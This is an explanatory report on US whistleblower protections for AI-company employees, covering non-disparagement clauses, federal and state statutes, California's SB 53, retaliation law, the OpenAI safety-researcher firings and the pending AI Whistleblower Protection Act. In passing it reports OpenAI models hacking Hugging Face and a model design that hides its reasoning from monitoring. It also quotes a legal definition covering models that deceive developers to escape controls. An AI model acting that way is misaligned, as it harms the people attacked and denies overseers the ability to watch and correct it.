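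Anthropic never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, according to its co-founder McCandlish. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, but that the company would honour its existing obligations, such as those in mutual agreements. AIWI reports that Anthropic has since removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and promised not to enforce old ones against employees who raise safety concerns. In November 2025 the company still had no public whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). AIWI notes that the policy Anthropic later published covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

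In October 2026, two researchers who had resigned from Google DeepMind in Britain revealed that their contracts imposed a lifetime ban on criticizing the company. A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the ban against people who leave. Google has removed the post-employment part of the ban for new hires but has not said whether it will amend existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

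An executive's promise not to enforce a clause is less secure than a signed release, because a later executive may decide to enforce it. AIWI warns that a published policy gives employees enforceable rights only if it explicitly grants them and the employment contract does not disclaim them. American technology companies commonly include disclaimers that preserve their freedom to dismiss staff at will.

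## Which safety reports United States law protects today

An employee whose contract does not protect her needs a statute that covers her, the problem she found and the person she reports it to. Congress has passed no whistleblower law for AI companies, and Sayidali and colleagues note that there is no single federal whistleblower law. She has to look for protection in federal laws on investor fraud and government contracts, and then in the law of the state where she works.

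### Five federal laws

| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and their subsidiaries, and some contractors' staff | Securities, mail, wire or bank fraud, breaches of SEC rules, other fraud on shareholders | A federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees of any company, listed or not | Violations of securities law | The SEC, in writing |
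| False Claims Act | Employees, contractors and agents | Fraud to get or keep government money | No fixed list; it can include a manager |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4712 | Employees of civilian agencies' contractors, subcontractors and grantees | Gross waste or mismanagement, contract-related lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement, courts or an internal investigator |
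| 10 U.S.C. § 4701 | The same for the Defense Department and NASA | The same | The same |

Only the two contractor statutes cover a danger that breaks no law. The other three deal with fraud. If a researcher fears that a model could help somebody make a nerve agent, those three protect her only if the company has also lied about the danger to investors or the government. In most cases she needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct is of a kind the statute covers, even if she turns out to be wrong.

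### What a stock-market listing changes

Suppose an engineer at an unlisted AI company tells her manager that the company misled investors about a safety test, and the manager fires her. Sarbanes-Oxley does not apply, because the company has no listed shares and files no public reports. Dodd-Frank applies to unlisted companies, but it protects only employees who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and she reported to her manager.

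The Supreme Court settled that point in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owns data centres, told senior managers but not the SEC about suspected securities violations, and lost his job. The justices ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the law defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. The engineer therefore has no claim under either law. Sarbanes-Oxley would have protected her conversation with her manager if her company had been listed at the time.

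The ruling gives staff at unlisted companies a reason to write to the SEC before they raise a problem internally, though most employers want to hear about problems first. Dodd-Frank also offers more money than Sarbanes-Oxley. An employee who wins a retaliation claim gets double back pay, and a whistleblower whose information leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10–30% of them. Sarbanes-Oxley provides for reinstatement, back pay with interest and special damages (Luskin, 2025, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*).

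Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta are already publicly traded. Anthropic has filed to go public, and Sarbanes-Oxley will cover its staff once the registration takes effect. Courts have generally refused to apply the Act's employment protections to people who work abroad, so Google DeepMind researchers in London probably can't rely on them, even though Alphabet is American.

A stock market listing also creates more statements that an employee can challenge. Listed companies must describe their main risks to investors. If a company says in a filing that it follows its safety rules when it does not, an employee who reports this may be reporting securities fraud. But a company that tells investors its models may be dangerous has not deceived them, so more candid filings make Sarbanes-Oxley less helpful to an employee who is worried about the danger itself.

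### What a government contract changes

Under the False Claims Act, a company is liable if it knowingly makes a false claim for government money and the falsehood is material, meaning important enough to affect the government's decision to pay. If an AI company tells an agency that a model passed the security tests in its contract, an engineer who knows the model failed can object internally or sue on the government's behalf. If her employer punishes her for either, it owes her double back pay. If her lawsuit succeeds, she normally receives 15–30% of what the government recovers.

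The contractor statutes could matter more for AI safety. Like the law covering federal employees, they protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, and they set no minimum number of deaths. A researcher whose employer sells a chatbot to a civilian agency might therefore be protected for warning a member of Congress that a new model is dangerous, even if the company has broken no law.

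It is uncertain whether Section 4712 protects reports of dangers unrelated to a federal contract or grant. The law requires that mismanagement, abuse of authority and lawbreaking relate to such a contract or grant, but sets no such condition for danger. Read literally, it would protect a researcher who reports a danger but has never worked on government business. An employer would argue that Congress was writing a law about contractors and did not mean to regulate safety across their whole business. The literal reading is stronger, but no AI employee is known to have tested it in court.

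Two further limits matter for AI companies. Section 4712 does not cover disclosures by employees of intelligence agencies' contractors if they concern the agencies' activities or something the employees discovered while working for the agencies. Some government agreements also may not count as contracts. The Defense Department announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's was an "other transaction", a flexible arrangement for prototypes that procurement law treats separately from ordinary contracts. An OpenAI employee relying on section 4701 would be safer if she could also point to a conventional contract.

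### State laws: California, New York and Illinois

California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees in every industry. It protects an employee who tells a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate about something she reasonably believes breaks a federal, state or local law. It is much broader than Sarbanes-Oxley because the law can concern any subject, from wages to computer hacking. But it does not protect an employee who reports a danger unless she reasonably believes that a law is being broken.

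The statute also leaves out independent contractors, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. AI companies often hire them for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Some may legally be employees whatever their contracts call them. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise, and the company normally has to prove, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. An AI company would struggle to prove that about testing models, although the presumption has many exceptions.

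An employee in California can also sue for wrongful discharge if her employer fired her in breach of public policy. Luskin thinks this claim gives AI workers significant rights without the hurdles in newer laws, but the courts require the policy to come from a constitution, statute or regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), California's supreme court relied on federal aviation safety rules to let an inspector sue after he complained that his employer was shipping defective aircraft parts. An AI employee will often have no comparable rule to cite.

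Since 2022, New York's Labor Law section 740 has protected workers who report a violation of law or a practice that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers former employees and most self-employed contractors. Workers can report to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes Congress, regulators and the police. Before reporting to a public body, a worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, but not if the danger is imminent and serious or if she reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. A court can order reinstatement and back pay, and punitive damages for malicious retaliation.

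New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers from 1 January 2027, relies on this existing law to protect whistleblowers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Act should still help them indirectly, because employees in New York will be able to report a breach of its requirements as a violation of law, without having to show that it endangered anyone.

Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states that mostly protect reports of lawbreaking. Illinois is another exception because its Whistleblower Act has, since January 2025, covered good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. Employees there have this protection without SB 315, the state's measure on frontier AI, although they could report breaches of any duties SB 315 places on their employers.

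### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and regulates frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. That month, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. The Public Press treats Anthropic as a large developer too. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so an employee may know better than the public whether the law covers her employer.

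#### Who may report what

The California Legislature's *SB 53* gives employees two kinds of protection. Section 1102.5 protects any employee of a frontier developer who reports a violation of SB 53, as it does for any other breach of the law. Only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

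A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or their theft or alteration, if it results in injury, death or property damage
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes injury or death
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

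The Institute for Law & AI shows that the definition of a covered employee can be read broadly or narrowly. Anyone in information security arguably deals with the risk of stolen model weights, so a broad reading could cover a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading might cover only the few people on the safety team who work on catastrophic risks. A court may eventually choose between these readings, but until then an employee has to guess whether she is covered before she sends a report.

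Any employee can report violations of the rules on false statements and incident reporting. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own published safety framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, so a software engineer who discovers that her company hid an incident can report it even if she is not a covered employee.

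#### The catastrophic-risk threshold

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

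Under these conditions, a small chance that a model helps to kill 10,000 people can qualify if a court considers the risk material, but the near-certainty of 40 deaths cannot. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a model could threaten hundreds of people through separate events and still fall outside the definition, because no single event is large enough. It also notes that a cyberattack directed by a human does not count, however much damage it does.

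SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and lawful activity of the federal government. The last exclusion could matter for military uses of AI. Luskin draws a comparison to the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful and harmed people's health for decades. The federal contractor statutes might help an employee in such a case, because they have no exclusion for lawful federal activity outside intelligence work.

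A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage either. This exclusion probably keeps stock-market losses from counting toward the $1 billion threshold, since otherwise almost any embarrassing failure at a company worth hundreds of billions could qualify as a catastrophe. The Public Press suggests that the exclusion limits what a whistleblower could sue to recover, but that reading is less natural.

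A covered employee may report her company's activities if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that they pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. She doesn't have to wait for a death or prove that one would have happened. The Public Press reports that employees are mostly protected only after harm has occurred, but this confuses the reporting rule with the separate definition of an incident, which determines who is covered and what companies must disclose.

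The law requires only a reasonable belief, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, overstated the problem when she complained that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to use it. But a careful employee may well doubt that she can justify an estimate of 50 casualties, and the Institute for Law & AI expects that doubt to deter people from coming forward. In New York, she would have to judge only whether the danger is substantial and specific, which is easier to do from test results.

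#### Who may receive the report

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public, even if the danger is imminent.

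California's law may not protect reports to Congress. It doesn't define "federal authority," and both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI question whether the term includes a member of Congress. Sarbanes-Oxley and the contractor statutes expressly mention Congress, so a company could argue that California's legislature would have done the same if it had meant to include Congress. An employee can avoid this argument by writing to the attorney general first.

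A protected report may still achieve little. The attorney general can pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, according to the Institute for Law & AI. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks either. SB 53 can therefore protect an employee's job without giving anyone the power to stop the model's release. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly summary of covered employees' reports, which should show whether anyone is using the law.

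#### Remedies

An employee who sues under SB 53 can recover her lawyers' fees if she wins. She can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could, for example, make the company take her back while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing the injunction would frighten other employees into silence, and the company can't suspend the order by appealing.

Lawyers disagree about whether employees can claim damages under the new provisions. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's advice to employers, assumes that they can. Luskin observes that the provisions do not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages. The provisions do preserve remedies under California's other laws, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 can seek damages under section 1102.5. An employee who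 reported a danger that broke no law is less certain to get damages. If she was fired, she could bring a wrongful-discharge claim, arguing that the firing violated a public policy now written into SB 53.

The state can penalize a company up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in that much in about 11 minutes. SB 53 sets a far higher maximum of $1 million for other breaches, such as hiding an incident. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious deterrent to retaliation than the state's penalty.

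### The September 2025 amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, amendments cut this down to employees in roles connected with critical safety incidents, the Public Press reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis written for a hearing on 11 September, says the changes were meant to "address opposition concerns". Besides the removal of contractors, it lists several that affect whistleblowers less directly:

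- some kinds of critical safety incident now count only if they cause actual harm
- false statements are lawful if the company made them reasonably and in good faith
- the maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million
- the bill no longer requires independent audits.

The first two changes reduce what an ordinary engineer can report, because her protection depends on a violation and a company now has fewer ways to violate the law. The loss of audits makes employees a more important source of information, but the bill protected fewer of them at the same time.

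California's governor had convened a working group of experts, which recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, had backed an early draft but called the later narrowing "concerning". The committee warned that some supporters might not have had time to reconsider, since the amendments had appeared only the week before.

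Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that it protects employees who report an unsafe practice even when the practice is legal, which he called "a very bold new step". His office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* had promoted the bill as protecting whistleblowers at leading AI labs. Wiener is right that section 1102.5 did not protect reports of unsafe but legal practices. But New York already protected them, and the Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, railways and cars protect contractors as well as employees and cover safety hazards that break no law. When asked, Wiener said he thought employees could report a concern before any harm occurred, and on this point the bill's text supports him against his critics. He said he couldn't remember the details of the late changes, and his office would not name the people involved.

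Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, gave the fullest defence. He said AI companies feared bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets, and that if too many people qualified, more of them would use the law unfairly. Out of Control's newsletter post *More on SB 53* goes further, arguing that California already protected whistleblowers well and that the new provisions have "serious side-effects".

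SB 53 protects reports to officials and within the company but not disclosures to the press, which weakens Gandhi's concern. Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets before sharing the reports. Including contractors would have given the attorney general more reports to read, some of them mistaken or malicious, but it would have exposed few secrets to competitors.

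In August 2026, after its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). If lawmakers amend the Act, they could also restore the protection for contractors.

### Three employees, seven sources of protection

The table shows how these laws apply to three people, each of whom reports to a government body that the relevant law allows. The first is a safety researcher who fears that a new model could help somebody build a biological weapon, although her company has broken no law. The second is an engineer outside the safety team who sees the company claim it completed safety tests that it skipped. The third is a self-employed contractor who finds a security flaw that could let an outsider steal the model's weights, though nobody has done so.

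| Law | Safety researcher, dangerous model | Engineer, false safety claim | Contractor, security hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | Yes, if the company is listed and the claim may defraud investors | Doubtful, even if the company misled investors about security |
| Dodd-Frank | No | Yes, if the claim may break securities law and she writes to the SEC | Doubtful, for the same reason |
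| False Claims Act | No | Yes, if the claim helped the company get government money | Yes, if the company lied about security to get government money |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4712 and 10 U.S.C. § 4701 | Probably, if the company is a federal contractor | Yes, if the claim broke a law related to the contract | Uncertain, because they mainly protect contractors' employees |
| California Labor Code § 1102.5 | No | Yes | No, unless the law treats her as an employee and the hole breaks a law |
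| SB 53 | Yes, if the danger meets the threshold | Makes the claim illegal if it concerns catastrophic risk, so § 1102.5 applies | No, unless the law treats her as a covered employee |
| New York Labor Law § 740 (if she works there) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |

The contractor would have more legal protection if she worked for a security firm instead of for herself, even if her job were the same. The Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that Sarbanes-Oxley can protect a private contractor's employees who report fraud involving a listed client. The federal contractor statutes could also cover her if her firm were a subcontractor on government work.

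The engineer is the best protected of the three because a false statement by the company breaks several laws. If the company had said nothing about its tests, she would lose most of her protection, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

Suppose instead that a product designer in San Francisco thinks her company's chatbot is making suicidal users worse. The deaths would happen one at a time, so SB 53's threshold would exclude them even if she were a covered employee. If the company had no federal contract and had broken no law, it could probably fire her for warning the attorney general. If she worked in its New York office and was fired for the same warning, she would have a good claim. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would reduce this difference between states. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described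 the bill as still pending in November.

Her best hope in California might be another safety law, the state's 2025 statute on companion chatbots, which requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. If her company operates a companion chatbot and ignores that procedure, section 1102.5 protects her when she reports the violation. Each new safety duty that a state places on AI companies gives their employees another kind of violation they can safely report.

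## Proving retaliation, and what the pending federal bill would change

Even if a statute covers an employee's report, she must connect the report to her punishment to win a retaliation case. Companies rarely write down that they are firing someone for complaining. They give another reason, such as poor performance or careless handling of secrets, and sometimes it is true. The result often depends on which side has to prove what the company would have done if she had not made the report.

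### The steps of a claim

Suppose an engineer tells her manager in March that the company lied to investors about a safety test. In May she copies test files to her own laptop, which company policy forbids. In June the company fires her and cites the laptop. She normally has to prove four things:

- She made a protected disclosure.
- The people who punished her knew about the report or suspected it.
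- The company punished her. This is obvious for a dismissal but harder to show for a dull new assignment.
- The report helped to cause the punishment.

The company can then defend itself by showing that it would have fired her over the laptop anyway.

Employees usually have to prove the causal link with circumstantial evidence. The engineer's case would be stronger if the company fired her soon after the report, changed its explanation over time, or kept colleagues who had also copied files. The company would want to show that it had fired other people for the same breach, or that it was already investigating her laptop when it learned of the report.

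### But-for cause and contributing factor

The hardest cases are those where the company fired an engineer both for her report and for another reason. Under the False Claims Act, most federal appeals courts apply a but-for test, which requires her to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report.

Under a contributing-factor test, the whistleblower has to prove only that her report played some part in the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her without the report. Sarbanes-Oxley, the federal contractor statutes, California's section 1102.5 and SB 53 all use this test.

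In most civil disputes, a party proves a fact by showing that it is more likely than not, meaning anything above 50%. Clear and convincing evidence must make the fact highly probable. Courts don't attach a number to this, but suppose it means 75%, and suppose the jury agrees that the engineer's report played some part. The outcome then depends on how likely the jury thinks it is that the company would have fired her over the laptop alone:

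| Chance that the company would have fired her anyway | But-for test | Contributing-factor test |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | She wins | She wins |
| 60% | She loses | She wins |
| 80% | She loses | She loses |

The choice of test matters only when the evidence is fairly balanced. This is common because most of the evidence about the company's reasons is in its files and its managers' memories.

The Supreme Court explained the contributing-factor test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a Sarbanes-Oxley case. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS later fired him and said it was cutting costs. A jury sided with Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury had not been required to find that UBS acted with retaliatory intent. The justices unanimously rejected that requirement. An employee must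 show that her report contributed to the employer's decision, but she does not have to show that the employer was hostile to her for reporting.

The test still has limits. In February 2025 the appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again, because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor could be anything that "tended to affect" the decision. The court thought this wording would let an employee win even if the report could have influenced the employer but did not.

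### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

The three had been trying to keep the reasoning of AI models readable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. New designs could let models do more of this reasoning without writing it out. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking.

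OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

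#### What each side says

Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that he received no details and nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

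All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a joint letter in which they also deny being The Information's source and say that board members and senior executives knew about their outside contacts. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the researchers of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. A week later it called the matter a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. KJZZ reports that OpenAI told NPR each researcher had broken its policies more than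 once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She added that Wang's access to the email account was not itself the problem.

#### How the steps would apply

Nobody disputes that OpenAI punished the three by firing them. They would find it harder to show that they had made a protected disclosure. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says he knows of no law that protects disclosures to a private safety organisation, and he thinks there probably shouldn't be one. He takes no firm view on whether the firings were justified.

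The researchers' warnings inside OpenAI are a better basis for a claim. In August, Balesni and others wrote a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak had objected internally that METR would not get enough access. The law can protect reports to managers and executives, but it may not cover the subject of these warnings. The design proposal looks more like policy advice than a report of lawbreaking, unless it identified a specific catastrophic danger that SB 53 covers.

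Balesni could probably show that OpenAI's leaders knew his views. He had posted a link to an earlier proposal by Greenblatt in an internal channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is less clear who decided to fire the three, and what those people knew.

Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI told them it fired them for talking to outside groups. Firing them for that reason would probably have been legal, so they would have to show that their internal warnings also contributed. The timing gives them some support, since they were fired only weeks after the proposal, but the leak came in between and could also explain the firings.

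OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence for its defence, and its public statements are too general to meet that standard. It would probably have to produce the investigation's findings, its written policies and records of how it had treated other staff who used Signal or mishandled information. It might not have to prove that the researchers leaked anything. An honest but mistaken belief that they had could still be a defence if OpenAI would have fired anyone it believed had leaked.

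OpenAI has not published what information it thinks each researcher mishandled, who received it or which rules it thinks they broke. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. METR might be able to say whether Korbak told it more than OpenAI had authorised, but it declined to comment on the firings. Other companies also guard such information. Anthropic's October agreement to give METR staff "employee-like access", for example, excludes model architectures.

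#### The response in Congress

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They set a deadline of 13 November and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups.

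Their letter cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two other employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives allegedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Those warnings were internal and described a specific weakness, so they look more like protected disclosures than the messages to Greenblatt do.

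If OpenAI does not answer, a House committee could subpoena the same records in the new Congress. California's attorney general sent the company an investigative subpoena the week of the firings, but Nolan describes it as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by supporters of whistleblowers, points out that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord on AI safety, which included a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Even if OpenAI had good reason to fire all three, its staff need to know what they may tell an evaluator. Korbak has asked companies to set clear rules for this and says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders.

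### Two earlier dismissals

#### Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. After an internal investigation, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* gives the employee's account. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models, and he sent it to board members after a serious incident. OpenAI gave him a formal warning, and months later fired him over a different document, which he had shared with outside researchers. He says he had removed anything sensitive from that document, and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning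 for human-level AI by 2027–28. OpenAI did not answer Transformer's request for comment, but it later told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI told him that the security memo was why he was being fired instead of warned. If he could prove that, it would be strong evidence under either test of causation, because it would show that he would have kept his job without the memo. His case would then depend mainly on whether the memo was a protected disclosure. It described weak security, which is not necessarily illegal.

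#### Ryan Beiermeister, 2026

Ryan Beiermeister led product policy at OpenAI until the company fired her in January 2026. She had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough. *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress, presents the firing as an example of a company dismissing safety warnings.

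According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI said it had fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation false, and the company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The stated reason does not involve her warning, whereas OpenAI's disputes with Aschenbrenner and the three researchers were partly about how they had raised or discussed safety. To defend itself under a contributing-factor test, OpenAI would have to show that it would have fired any executive after a similar complaint.

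### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill before Congress would create a federal claim for employees in cases like these. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It would apply to any employer engaged in commerce, including hospitals that use AI as well as companies that develop it.

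The bill protects reports on three subjects:

- violations of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI
- security failures that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI
- any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct falls into one of these categories. There is no minimum number of deaths and no limit to particular job titles, so the bill avoids the two main restrictions in SB 53. Its effect on each step of a claim would be as follows:

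| Step | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Protected disclosure | Cover some dangers that break no law, in every state. Allow reports to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with power to act |
| Knowledge | Leave the employee to show that the employer acted because of her report |
| Punishment | Include threats, harassment, blacklisting and worse terms after she leaves, as well as dismissal |
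| Causal link | Require only a contributing factor, at least in Labor Department proceedings |
| Employer's defence | Require clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway, again at least in Labor Department proceedings |

The bill's danger category covers reports of a failure to respond to a danger, while New York's law covers reports of the danger itself. If a tester found that a model gives useful help with a nerve agent, told her manager that afternoon and lost her job the next day, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond, so she had no failure to report. A judge might well reject that argument, but Congress could rule it out by protecting reports of the danger as well.

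#### Complaint, deadlines and remedies

An employee would begin by filing a complaint with the Labor Department. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

The bill allows a lawsuit up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after the employee knew or should have known the important facts, with a limit of ten years. But an employee can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department, and that stage follows the procedure in an aviation whistleblower law, 49 U.S.C. § 42121(b), which gives employees 90 days to complain. If the bill had already been in force, somebody fired on 1 October 2026 would have had until 30 December to file, and could have gone to court from late June 2027. An employee who relied on the six-year period could miss the 90-day deadline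 and lose her claim.

The bill takes its burdens of proof from the same aviation law and expressly applies them only to complaints at the Labor Department. Its provisions on court cases cover juries and time limits but do not mention the burden of proof, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley expressly applies the aviation law's burdens in court too. An AI company could therefore argue that a jury should use the but-for test. The employee would reply that the lawsuit continues the same claim, and that Congress can't have meant her to face a harder test because the department was slow. Her reply is persuasive, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding one sentence to the bill.

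Under the bill, an employee who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and her legal costs. Doubling lost pay matters less for people who find new jobs quickly. If an engineer earning $400,000 a year immediately took a job paying $300,000 and won two years later, she would have lost $200,000 in pay and would receive $400,000 plus interest. The shares she lost could be worth far more. The bill does not mention shares, but a court might include them in her other losses.

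The bill would bar employers from using any contract or policy to take away these rights, or from forcing employees into arbitration before they seek help from the Labor Department or a court. Agreements like OpenAI's old exit agreements could no longer remove the right to report, but the bill does not directly prohibit a company from asking people to promise not to criticise it.

#### Would it have helped the OpenAI employees?

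The bill would have helped Aschenbrenner most, because weak protection against model theft fits its definition of a security vulnerability almost exactly. OpenAI might still have argued that an outside director does not work for the company and so was not a permitted recipient. Beiermeister could have argued that she had reported a failure to deal with a danger to public health, though OpenAI could still have offered its stated reason for firing her as a defence.

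The bill would have helped Korbak, Balesni and Wang less. It might have protected their internal warnings if those described a sufficiently specific danger. It would not have protected their messages to METR or Greenblatt, because it does not cover disclosures to private evaluators. It does cover people who assist a government or congressional investigation, but OpenAI, not the government, had invited METR.

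### Gaps and objections

The bill's supporters include the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project, according to The Legal 500. They argue that AI workers have no clear and safe way to take concerns to the federal government. The text would leave several groups and situations out:

- It does not protect reports to journalists, however urgent the danger.
- It may not protect a report to the government's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models but is neither a regulator nor a police agency.
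- An evaluator that the AI company does not pay has no claim against the company if it withdraws access in response to a critical report.
- The bill offers no reward like the SEC's, and it does not give any agency the power or duty to act on what an employee reports.

Protecting disclosures to private evaluators would be controversial, and Bullock's doubts about it are reasonable, because a company can't run a secure laboratory if any employee may decide which outsiders see its designs. Congress could instead protect disclosures to evaluators that the company or the government has already approved, on subjects within the evaluation. Under that rule, Korbak's case would depend on whether what he sent fell within METR's assignment.

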